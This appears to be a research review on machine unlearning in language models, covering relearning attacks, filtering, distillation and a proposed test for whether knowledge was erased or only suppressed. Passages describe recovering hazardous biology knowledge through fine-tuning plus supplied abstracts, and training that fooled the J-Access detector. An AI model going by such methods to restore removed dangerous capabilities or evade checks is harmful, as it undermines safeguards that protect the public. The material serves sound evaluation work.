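|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term, deep | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term, shallow | 0.34 | 80.0% |
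| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 69.5% |

The gradient-ascent models are better evidence than the RMU models. The deep gradient-ascent model scored higher than the shallow one on a test of general usefulness (0.56 against 0.44), so greater damage is unlikely to explain why it resisted recovery. There are no usefulness scores for the two RMU models, and the deep one may simply have been harder to retrain.

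### Training a model to pass the test

If a low J-Access score is associated with slower recovery, a developer might try to lower the score directly. Song and colleagues tried this by penalizing the model during unlearning whenever the Jacobian lens could detect the forgotten names. They trained three models at each penalty strength.

| Strength of penalty | J-Access | Depth score | Facts that returned |
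|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |

J-Access fell as intended, but more facts came back after retraining, and the depth score hardly changed. The penalty applied only to what the lens could detect, so training could reduce it by changing how the hidden states represented the names, without removing the knowledge behind them. The experiment was small and the fall in J-Access was modest, but a developer who relied on J-Access would have chosen the models that recovered the most facts. Song and colleagues recommend keeping such tests separate from training and checking them against actual recovery.

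The depth score also failed here. With a penalty of 5, it was 0.78, just above the threshold Lee and colleagues propose for calling a model erased, yet more than a third of the facts returned. A model trained to prefer "I don't know" had nearly the same score, 0.81, but regained only 2%. Song and colleagues did not train any model to raise its depth score, so it is unclear whether the score would remain informative under the same pressure.

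## What would real removal look like?

Most unlearning methods adjust a model until it gives the desired outputs. At best, its outputs then match those of a model that never learned the material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built a model with matching outputs and found that it still relearned the material unusually fast.

They began with a small language model that had learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. The aim was to remove the Korean. A never-trained reference of the same size had learned from the English alone. The researchers trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions on both English and Korean text. This training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of predictions differ:

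D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v)).

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the reference and the copy give to v as the next token, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero only when all the probabilities match. If the reference gives two tokens 50% each, D is about 0.51 when the copy gives them 90% and 10%, and about 0.0002 when it gives them 51% and 49%. By the end of training, the divergence was close to zero.

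The researchers also trained a second copy from random weights. They trained both copies and the reference on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates. The formerly bilingual copy learned Korean much faster than the reference, while the copy trained from random weights learned at about the reference's pace. They got the same result when the unwanted ability was multiplication and division and the model had to keep addition and subtraction.

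The two copies gave almost the same predictions, so testing their ordinary outputs could hardly have shown which one would relearn quickly. The difference had to come from their weights. The copying itself cannot have caused it, because the fresh copy went through the same training. However, the experiment does not show how much Korean the first copy had kept, since even a partial trace can speed up learning.

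### Copying a model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. A fresh network trained this way can learn only what the original model's outputs reveal. If an unlearned model still has Korean in its weights but its outputs never reveal it, the copy cannot learn Korean from them.

Developers rarely have a reference model that was never trained on the unwanted data, so Lee and colleagues copied unlearned models instead. They tested three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. Each fresh copy relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than the unlearned model it came from, and some were almost as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

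The quality of the original unlearning matters. In the arithmetic test, RMU left a model that solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. The method that evens out predictions did better, leaving a model that solved 80% of the former and 1.3% of the latter. The copy of the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning, perhaps because the RMU model still showed some of the unwanted ability.

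Training a fresh copy costs about as much as training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, which only partly destroys the unlearned model before repairing it. It changes each weight θ to

(1 − α) · θ + α · β · N,

where N is a random number, α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β sets the amount of noise. Suppose a weight is 0.8, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and N is 0.5. The new weight is 0.32 + 0.03, or 0.35. The damaged model then trains to copy the undamaged unlearned one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

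More damage made the models more resistant but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

Even 60% of the compute used for pretraining is a lot for a large model. The researchers tried a much lighter repair on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, using text equal to 0.015% of the original training data. The model became more resistant to relearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and usefulness.

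In that test, UNDO shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. Scaling the weights back up would reverse the shrinking, so any erasure must have happened during the brief repair. The slower relearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

### Models that never saw the material

Developers can avoid the need for removal by filtering unwanted material out of the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons, training several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms, removing 8% to 10% of the total. A gentler version sent flagged documents meant for the last phase of training to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. The filtered models did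 no worse on unrelated tests.

Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To measure the missing knowledge more accurately, the researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added safeguards after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts the hidden states that harmful text produces, as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models had little suppressed knowledge,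 since training on unrelated text often restores such knowledge.

A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts. Removing knowledge from a model therefore reduces the risk of misuse but does not eliminate it.

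Removing whole documents also discards useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, and the model was not trained to predict the medical ones. In one version, the model still read those tokens. In the other, it read a placeholder instead. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less harm to the model's knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

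The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

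Yet a linear probe could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one. A probe's ability to detect a topic therefore does not necessarily show that the model knows anything about it.

### Pushing against the knowledge during pretraining

Filtering leaves the discarded documents unused. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of them to train the model away from medicine while it learned everything else. They first ranked the documents by how medical they were and discarded the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the tokens and included about 99% of the medical documents. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the discarded documents. This added about 2% to the computation.

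They compared this model with one that had only the document filter, one that had a token filter, and one that had the document filter followed by RMU. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database and counted how many tokens it needed to predict unseen papers as well as a model with no filtering. The table shows these counts in millions of tokens for models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1,030 million parameters.

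| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression during pretraining multiplied the fine-tuning needed by about 20 and did little harm to the model's prediction of general text. At 521 million parameters, gradient ascent on the same documents raised the requirement by only 6% when applied after pretraining, but more than thirteenfold when applied during it. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary training between suppression steps maintains the model's other abilities.

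The models' medical ability before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of their resistance. The largest RMU model did worse on medical questions than the model with suppression during pretraining, but it needed about a fourteenth as many tokens to catch up.

The contrast was even clearer when Glarou and Jaggi changed the training algorithm. The algorithm keeps a running record of past updates, which influences the next one, and they normally kept separate records for learning and suppression. When they used one shared record for a model of 113 million parameters, its extra loss on medical papers was 10.99 instead of 0.47, as if the suppression were far deeper. But almost all of the difference disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the two models needed about the same number of tokens to catch up. Sharing the record also did far more damage to the model's predictions of biology papers.

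It took only 2.09 million tokens, 0.01% of the number used in pretraining, to overcome even the most resistant model. The study pretrained each model only once and used a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the trend across sizes may not continue in larger models or other subjects.

### Why RMU looks better in one study than in the other

RMU seems to perform differently in the two 2026 studies. Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, one treated with RMU needed about 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as one with document filtering alone. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, and one trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many as the RMU model.

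The studies addressed different questions. Rathi and Radford used RMU as an alternative to filtering, so their model had learned medicine normally before RMU disrupted it. Fine-tuning only had to reverse the disruption, which was faster than teaching a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data. That model had little medical knowledge to recover, so fine-tuning had to teach the material as well as undo the disruption. The results are compatible, and both suggest that RMU mainly adds a small obstacle.

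RMU created this obstacle, but it also more than doubled the filtered model's extra loss on biology questions, from 0.44 to 1.13. *Confess What You Know* (2026) found a similar problem in another setting. When a removal request included material that the model had never memorised, training on that material contributed little to forgetting but caused most of the damage to other knowledge.

The difference between 0.10 and 0.15 million tokens is also very small. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model needed two or three steps and the RMU model about one more. Suppression during pretraining needed about 51 steps, so its gap from RMU is much more reliable.

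### What the speed of relearning can show

A model can catch up quickly on material it never learned. With document filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's largest model caught up in only two or three steps, which would look like recovery in an unlearned model.

A model can also be slower to learn material than one that never learned it. By Ebbinghaus's formula, the model with suppression during pretraining had savings of about −1,900%. The suppression had made medicine harder to learn, but the model could still have retained some medical knowledge. Relearning speed therefore does not prove whether knowledge was suppressed or erased.

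The choice of test matters too. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million, about 3,000 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues measured correct answers to questions and used a fixed, low learning rate, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the text of papers and chose the learning rate that worked fastest. A model can get better at predicting papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough medicine to answer questions.

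Glarou and Jaggi checked this by testing their models on questions just as the models caught up on PubMed text. The table shows the results for models with 521 million parameters. Each number is how much higher the model's loss per token of the right answer is than the unfiltered model's. A value of 1.54 means that the model typically gives each token about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it.

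| Method | Medical questions, before | Medical questions, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 5.33 | 2.32 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The filtered model caught up on PubMed text but got no better at medical questions, so it had not quickly gained useful medical knowledge. Fine-tuning the RMU model removed nearly all of the extra deficit that RMU had caused, returning it to about the level that filtering alone had produced.

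The model with suppression during pretraining kept a deficit on medical questions that was 0.78 larger than the filtered model's. But its deficit on other questions was also 0.56 larger, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning. Much of the remaining medical deficit may be general damage rather than a specific loss of medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their method reduces the knowledge in the model or only makes that knowledge harder to build on.

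### Making removal from a finished model last longer

Filtering and suppression during pretraining work only for material that developers know they want to exclude. *Pristine Models* (2026) reports that isolating restricted concepts during the pretraining of image generators reduced accuracy on those concepts to 0% and preserved other concepts better than editing the finished model did. But new restrictions can arise after pretraining, and developers then need a method that works on a finished model.

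*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tries to make such removal last by targeting the minor directions in the hidden states, along which the states vary only slightly, instead of the dominant ones. The texts used for relearning tend to share the dominant directions with the removed material, so they push consistently against any change made there. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses is about

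1 − exp(−c · s · t),

where s is the amount of variation in that direction, t is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose c · s is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one. After three steps, relearning has reversed about 95% of the change in the dominant direction but only 3% of the change in the minor one.

The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from each hidden state before calculating the unlearning loss. If a state is (5, 0.3) and the first number is its component along a dominant direction, the loss depends only on the 0.3. MCU can be added to existing methods, including RMU and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain blocks away from their original values.

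The researchers used Deeb and Roger's split test on Llama 3.1 8B, so the retraining did not supply the tested answers. The original model scored 64.0% on hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU, where the original model scored 65.1%. CIR is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
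|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

MCU alone barely reduced the recovery. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and adding MCU brought the final score close to guessing. The combination also worked on the dates of historical events, where the model scored 30.9% after relearning, compared with 68.4% originally. This is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, and the model lost little general knowledge.

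Even so, the result does not establish that the knowledge was erased. The researchers use their equation to explain the resistance as slow recovery rather than missing information, although they argue that relearning cannot reliably rebuild the minor directions, however long it continues. They leave rounding the weights and attacking through prompts for future work. Rounding would be a natural next test, since it brought back knowledge after other kinds of unlearning.

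### Facts that follow from other facts

Even if a method perfectly erased every fact on a list, people could still deduce those facts from others left in the model. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. Unlearning might erase this fact but leave two others, that Xavier Ross is her husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can work out the erased one, at least under the simple family rules of the example.

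Let K be the facts that the model knew and U the facts that it has lost. Wu and colleagues call a fact k deeply unlearned if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U),

where K \ U is what the model still knows and Ω(K \ U) is everything that follows from it by a given set of rules. In the example, the model has to lose the fact about Camila's child and at least one of the other two. It need not lose both, so there is usually more than one way to remove a fact with the least possible loss.

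If the facts about the husband and the father are in the retain set, leaving them in the model meets the retraining definition of erasure but not the information definition, as with the WHO's founding year.

To measure success, Wu and colleagues compare the lost facts with each smallest sufficient set M and take the best match:

recall = max |U ∩ M| / |M|.

If a model forgets only the fact about Camila's child, it has lost one of the two facts in a smallest set, so its recall is 1/2. A second measure is the share of all other facts that the model keeps.

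They built a test from 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules such as the one linking husbands, fathers and children. After fine-tuning four language models on these facts, they tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO and two that first overtrain a copy of the model on the unwanted fact and then steer the original away from it.

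Gradient ascent easily removed the chosen fact alone, with little loss of other knowledge. But removing everything that implied the fact could mean removing more than ten others, and no method removed an average of 80% of the targeted facts while keeping 80% of the rest. The best result, from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, kept 77%. The models lost more of their knowledge of other family relationships than of facts such as jobs and birthplaces, probably because those relationships resembled the facts being removed.

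The true results may be worse than these scores suggest. Wu and colleagues counted a fact as lost when the model no longer answered a direct question correctly, so some of the facts may have been suppressed rather than erased. The models also learned these facts in fine-tuning, which may make them easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. But the larger models kept more of their other knowledge than the smaller ones, and all four are small by current standards.

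Adding every related fact to the forget set would require a developer to know all the ways someone could deduce the target, and each addition could remove something people want the model to know. *Confess What You Know* found that trying to remove facts the model never learned could also do damage for no benefit. But a request that is too narrow leaves memorised material behind.

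## What does the comparison with pseudodementia suggest about testing a model, and where does it mislead?

When a depressed patient fails a memory test or a model stops answering after fine-tuning, the low score alone does not show the cause. The table compares the two cases. Its clinical percentages come from the review by Connors and colleagues, who lost track of another 15% of the patients.

| | Pseudodementia | Model after fine-tuning or unlearning |
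|---|---|---|
| Presenting loss | Poor memory, attention and speed, with a low score on a short test | A low score on questions the model used to answer |
| Possible causes | Depression, conversion disorder, psychosis or bipolar disorder, sometimes along with an early brain disease | A changed answer format, a push towards new answers, deliberate suppression, or damage to the knowledge itself |
| Treatment | Antidepressants, electroconvulsive therapy | Better prompts, undoing part of the weight change, retraining |
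| Recovery | 53% no longer met the criteria for dementia | From almost nothing to almost everything, depending on how the loss came about |
| Residual deficit | Some problems with attention, learning and memory can persist in remission | Some answers stay missing after retraining, and other abilities may be worse |
| Later decline | 33% developed irreversible dementia | Possible, but only if the weights change again |
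| Markers | Cued recall, brain scans and spinal fluid, none of them decisive | Probes, lenses and activation patching, which can miss knowledge or detect traces the model cannot use |

In both patients and models, a temporary and a lasting loss can occur together, as in Shraberg's 85-year-old patient and the models Palit and colleagues studied. A test should therefore measure how much of a lost ability returns, instead of labeling each loss "suppressed" or "erased".

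Rare conditions also cause the same trouble in both fields. Even a good sign of pseudodementia will mostly pick out people with dementia, because they are so much more numerous. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, calculated the equivalent for an auditor who wants to identify the records a developer has deleted from a model. If π is the share of records that are deleted, t the share of deleted records that the auditor flags and f the share of other records flagged by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is

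precision = π · t / (π · t + (1 − π) · f).

If there is one deleted record for every 100 others, and a method catches 95% of the deleted records but wrongly flags 1% of the others, only 49% of its flags are correct. The two best methods in the study ranked a deleted record above a retained one in more than 99% of comparisons, but at the same ratio, between 37% and 79% of their flags would be correct.

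### Where the comparison breaks down

An antidepressant does not teach a patient lost memories, so if an old memory returns and nobody has supplied it, the patient must have kept it. Retraining a model on lost material, however, supplies the answers. The nearest counterpart to a drug is a change to the weights that contains no answers, such as rounding the weights or removing the strongest component of the change that fine-tuning made. Both methods have brought back knowledge in some models.

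Clinical recovery also means something different from recovery in a model. The Mini-Mental State Examination mostly measures what a patient can do now, such as give today's date or remember a short list of words for a few minutes. A normal score after treatment shows that attention and learning work again, but not that any particular memory from before the illness survived. Someone testing a model's facts wants to know whether those particular facts survived fine-tuning.

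A developer can copy a model and begin every attempt to recover a capability from identical weights, so a failed attempt does not affect the next one. Doctors cannot start over with a patient. In Brodaty's account, a 78-year-old man did not respond to his first antidepressant and recovered after going into hospital and taking another. His doctors could not go back to find out whether the first drug would have worked with more time, or whether he would have improved anyway. A developer may also be able to train a reference model that never saw the material. Psychiatrists have no version of the patient who never formed the memory, so they can only compare the patient with other people of similar age and education.

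Follow-up also differs between patients and models. Patients who recover from pseudodementia need later check-ups because Alzheimer's disease advances on its own. A model's weights change only when someone trains, edits or rounds them, so a model left on a disk for ten years would perform as it did on the first day. Whether to retest a model therefore depends on what has happened to its weights since the last test, not on how much time has passed.

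A product built around a model can change even when the model's weights do not. It may look up answers in a search index or in notes saved from earlier conversations, much as people with dementia rely on notes and calendars. Xu, Du and colleagues therefore distinguish between removing knowledge from the weights and deleting an item from an index, cache or memory. To test the weights alone, a tester has to switch these aids off.

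The largest practical difference may be what the people involved hope to find. Doctors want the patient to recover, so they have a reason to try another treatment, but a developer who wants to show that dangerous knowledge is gone has a reason to stop after the first failed attempt to recover it. Someone without a stake in the result should decide how hard to try, preferably before the test begins.

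A patient's failure to respond to treatment, like a model's failure to respond to retraining, may mean that the method was poor, not that the ability has been destroyed. The 60-year-old executive recovered only with a second treatment, and Deeb and Roger had to try many retraining settings on the model built to resist harmful fine-tuning.

### A test in seven steps

These similarities and differences suggest a test with the following steps, in order. The "altered" model is the one that lost the ability, and the "original" is the same model before the loss.

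1. Define the capability and set aside the questions that will measure it.
2. Try other prompts and cues.
3. Look for signs of the knowledge inside the model.
4. Retrain the original, the altered and the never-trained model in the same way.
5. Repeat the retraining with more effort.
6. Measure what is still missing, including knowledge that nobody meant to remove.
7. Test again after further training on unrelated material.

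### Choosing the questions and checking the measure

The held-out questions should cover facts that cannot be inferred from the retraining data, as in Deeb and Roger's split test. It is best to have two sets, one for choosing the retraining settings and one for the final score. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and recorded accuracy after each of six passes through the data, which gives up to 36 chances for a lucky result. If the same questions are used both to select the best run and to score it, the measured recovery will include some of that luck.

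Testing an unlearning method on one target is not enough to judge it. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a simple task in which a model learns which colours go with which shapes and then has to forget one pair, such as a red circle. Of the 20 approaches they tested, only retraining from scratch worked for every pair that someone might ask to remove.

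Next, the tester needs to check the measure on cases where the right answer is known. Gulati and Wunder did this for membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. Developers often accept that a model has forgotten some records if such a test can no longer distinguish them from records the model never saw. The usual score is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen forgotten record above a randomly chosen comparison record. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score far from 0.5 in either direction means the test can tell the two groups apart.

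Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models with and without the records to be forgotten. A valid test should give about 0.5 for the models fine-tuned without them. The test gave 0.47 for both models on a collection of scientific abstracts, but 0.12 and 0.26 on a collection of book passages, so models that did not contain the records would have failed it.

The likely reason is that the comparison passages came from different books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused passages from the same pool as the forgotten ones, one model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They made this change after seeing the problem and did not repeat it with the other model. Spinal-fluid tests for Alzheimer's disease have the same problem when researchers compare patients with healthy volunteers instead of depressed people.

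A membership score can also recover when the ability does not. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, unlearning cut the score from 0.71 to 0.26 and relearning raised it to 0.75, but the model's accuracy on the forget set was still only 2.1%.

*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and recommends that every claim of removal name its reference model and explain how that model was made. The reference model also shows which abilities should remain, since unlearning should not remove any ability that a model trained without the forget set still has.

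### Prompts, cues and internal signs

It makes sense to try different prompts before retraining a model, because prompting takes less compute and doesn't change the weights. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to reason in Greek. All 12 versions seemed to have lost three percentage points on common-sense questions, which looked like ordinary forgetting. When the researchers asked the same questions but restricted the form of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Repeating the experiment 12 times did not reveal the error because every version had the same problem with the answer format.

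If a new format does not help, the tester can supply part of the answer, as doctors do in tests of cued recall. This needs controls, as experiments on Llama 3.1 by Sok and colleagues show. Giving the model the right first token raised accuracy, a general opening phrase made no difference, and a plausible but wrong first token lowered it, so the benefit depended on what the cue contained. A never-trained model should get the same cue, because it may be able to guess the rest of the answer.

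The cue's strength also varies between languages. The first token of an English answer usually covers several letters, while that of a Russian answer is often a single letter. The cue helped less in Russian, so a tester who used the same method in both languages might wrongly conclude that the model had lost more of its Russian knowledge.

Sok and colleagues' results also suggest that access is a matter of degree. The cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand.

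The tester should next examine internal signs and use them to write down a prediction before any retraining. The J-Access score of Song and colleagues gives some indication of how readily a model will recover, but not of which facts will return. A negative reading is even weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger note that probes get low accuracy on models treated with RMU, which disrupts hidden states, although some prompts can still bring out the knowledge.

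A measure can also miss a real deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues trained 502 models to compare those that had seen a given example with those that had not. Their test often failed to detect that an example was missing. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the absence only when the researchers looked beyond the 36 dimensions of the hidden state that the output layer used. It missed other deletions however many dimensions they examined.

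They also proved that a measure based on too few numbers cannot keep many deletions apart. Suppose a separate score for each of n examples must respond strongly when that example is deleted, and at most ρ times as strongly when another one is. If each score is a weighted sum of the same d numbers, then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ²).

For 1,000 examples and a ρ of 0.1, the measure needs at least 91 numbers, though having 91 does not guarantee that the scores will work. This limit applies even if the developer carries out the deletion by perfect retraining.

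### Retraining three models

Internal signs can guide the retraining, but the retrained models provide the main evidence. The original, the altered and the never-trained model all train on the same facts and then answer the same held-out questions. The recovery fraction is

R = (altered − never-trained) / (original − never-trained),

where each term is a model's accuracy after retraining. If R is 0, the altered model did no better than a model that never learned the material. If R is 1, it did as well as the original. Song and colleagues use a fraction of the same form for J-Access, but they apply it to hidden states before retraining.

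*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the same principle to models that store networks of linked facts. It compares each unlearned model with a retrained one given the same further training. It also describes earlier work on image models with a similar standard, where an unlearned model passes only if it performs no better than the retrained model after both have relearned.

The original model needs retraining too, since extra training can improve any model. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a model that had unlearned and then relearned the forget set scored 83.8% on it, while the original, without the extra training, had scored 78.9%. Using 78.9% as the upper end of the scale would exaggerate the recovery.

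"In the same way" should mean with the same data, the same range of settings and the same number of attempts. A learning rate that suits the original may be too low for the altered model, so testing both at a single setting could hide a recovery. Lee and colleagues compared the strongest result for each model. Their formerly bilingual model also relearned Korean faster than the reference at every learning rate, so the choice of settings is unlikely to have produced the difference.

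### Three invented results

Suppose that, after retraining, the original model answers 82% of the held-out questions correctly and the never-trained model answers 34%, a difference of 48 points. The table shows three possible results for the altered model, with Deeb and Roger's recovery rate in the last column for comparison.

| Altered model's accuracy | Calculation of R | R | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
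| 74% | (74 − 34) / 48 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 58% | (58 − 34) / 48 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 36% | (36 − 34) / 48 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

An R of 0.83 is strong evidence that most of the lost capability was suppressed, because the altered model gave many answers that were not in the retraining data and that the never-trained model could not infer. The remaining 17% may have been erased, or the retraining may have been too weak to restore it.

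If R is 0.50, some of the knowledge survived, but not necessarily half of it, because R measures performance after one particular treatment rather than the amount of information in the weights.

With an R of 0.04, the altered model did about as well as the never-trained reference model. The knowledge may have been erased, or the retraining may have failed to reach it. The recovery rate of 0.44 would be misleading. Subtracting a guessing score of 25% from both accuracies would lower it to 0.19, which is still too high because the reference model did nine points better than guessing.

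R can also fall below 0 or above 1, and the tester should report such values unchanged. A negative R means the altered model learned less than the reference did. The altered model may be damaged, or its training may have made the subject hard to learn, as in the models that Glarou and Jaggi trained against medicine during pretraining.

### Allowing for noise

With a limited number of questions, luck affects all three accuracies. Deeb and Roger tested each model on two sets of 157 facts, and they calculate that chance could move an accuracy by up to about 5.5 points in either direction (a 95% margin). If the three errors are independent and each has a margin of e points, the margin for R is roughly

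e · √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²) / (original − never-trained).

With e at 5.5, the three results become 0.83 ± 0.15, 0.50 ± 0.14 and 0.04 ± 0.16. The first two are clearly above zero. The third could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.20, so it would be wrong to report that nothing came back. Narrowing its margin to 0.04 would take 16 times as many questions, or about 5,000. In practice the margins may be smaller, because all three models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

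R is also unreliable when the gap between the original and the reference is small. If they scored 40% and 36%, an error of one point in the altered model's accuracy would change R by 0.25. Gulati and Wunder use a similar fraction, based on changes in the model's error, and do not accept a result if the denominator is too close to zero. A small gap usually means that a model can work out the answers without having learned them, in which case the tester needs different questions. Testers should always report the three accuracies with R so that readers can see how large the gap was.

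Asking more questions does not remove the variation between training runs. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if their answers were no more than 0.03 apart on a distance measure. But models with the same learning history were about 0.04 apart only because their training used different random numbers, so even models that ought to count as equivalent would have failed.

It is therefore worth training several comparison models that were never trained on the capability. If three of them scored 31%, 34% and 37% after retraining, an altered model that scored 36% would be within their range, while one that scored 58% would be far above it.

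Gulati and Wunder also measured how much a model changes when nothing is deleted. Repeating the original fine-tuning with different random numbers had almost no effect, on average, on the model's error on the forget set. A routine update with 200 new records raised that error. The increase was 13% as large as the one from true deletion for the scientific abstracts, and 6% as large for the books. An ordinary update can therefore look like a small amount of forgetting.

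Each run needs to be judged separately, because an average can misrepresent the individual models. Gulati and Wunder describe one unlearning setting that met two of their requirements on average across three runs, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. Similarly, R values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.95 have an average of 0.34, which is not close to any of the three.

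### What the middle result needs

An R of 0.50 has at least four possible explanations. Half of the facts may have returned while the rest stayed missing. Every fact may have become a little easier to recall. The retraining may have stopped too early, or general damage to the altered model may prevent it from doing better.

To help separate the first two, the tester can retrain several copies of the altered model on different selections of facts and see which held-out questions each copy answers correctly. If every copy gets the same questions right, the model has probably recovered some facts and not others. If the questions answered correctly vary from copy to copy, weak traces of many facts are more likely. The never-trained models need the same analysis, because some questions are easier to guess.

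Luo, Yin and colleagues show why an overall score cannot settle this. Suppose a score should be high only if a model has lost both fact 1 and fact 2. One model has lost facts 1 and 3, another has lost facts 2 and 3, and a third has lost facts 1 and 2. If the third model's internal measurements lie exactly halfway between those of the other two, any score that is a weighted sum of the measurements will give the third model the average of the other two models' scores. It therefore cannot be high for the third model and low for both of the others.

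To check whether retraining stopped too early, the tester can use more facts, more steps, other learning rates and another question format, but must give all three models the same opportunity. Suppose that ten times as much training raises the original to 84% and the never-trained model to 40%. If the altered model reaches 78%, R becomes 38/44, or 0.86, and most of what seemed lost was suppressed. If it reaches only 62%, its accuracy has risen by four points but R is still 0.50, because the extra training improved the other two models as well.

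If the score stays at 0.50 under several different kinds of retraining, a lasting loss is more plausible. The tester then has to check whether the loss is specific to the forgotten material. Suppose that, after retraining, the original model scores 80% on retained material and the altered model scores 60%. The altered model is then 25% below the original on retained material and 29% below it on forgotten material, so general damage could explain most of the deficit. If the altered model scored 79% on retained material, the loss would be much more specific to the forgotten material.

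Gulati and Wunder's results show how easily damage can be mistaken for forgetting. They tried seven strengths of an unlearning method that combines gradient ascent with training on retained data. Four of these gave an average membership score close to 0.5, which many developers would accept as success, but all four badly damaged the model. Perplexity on retained material, a measure of how poorly the model predicts that text, rose by a factor of at least 13 and, in the worst case, nearly 50 million.

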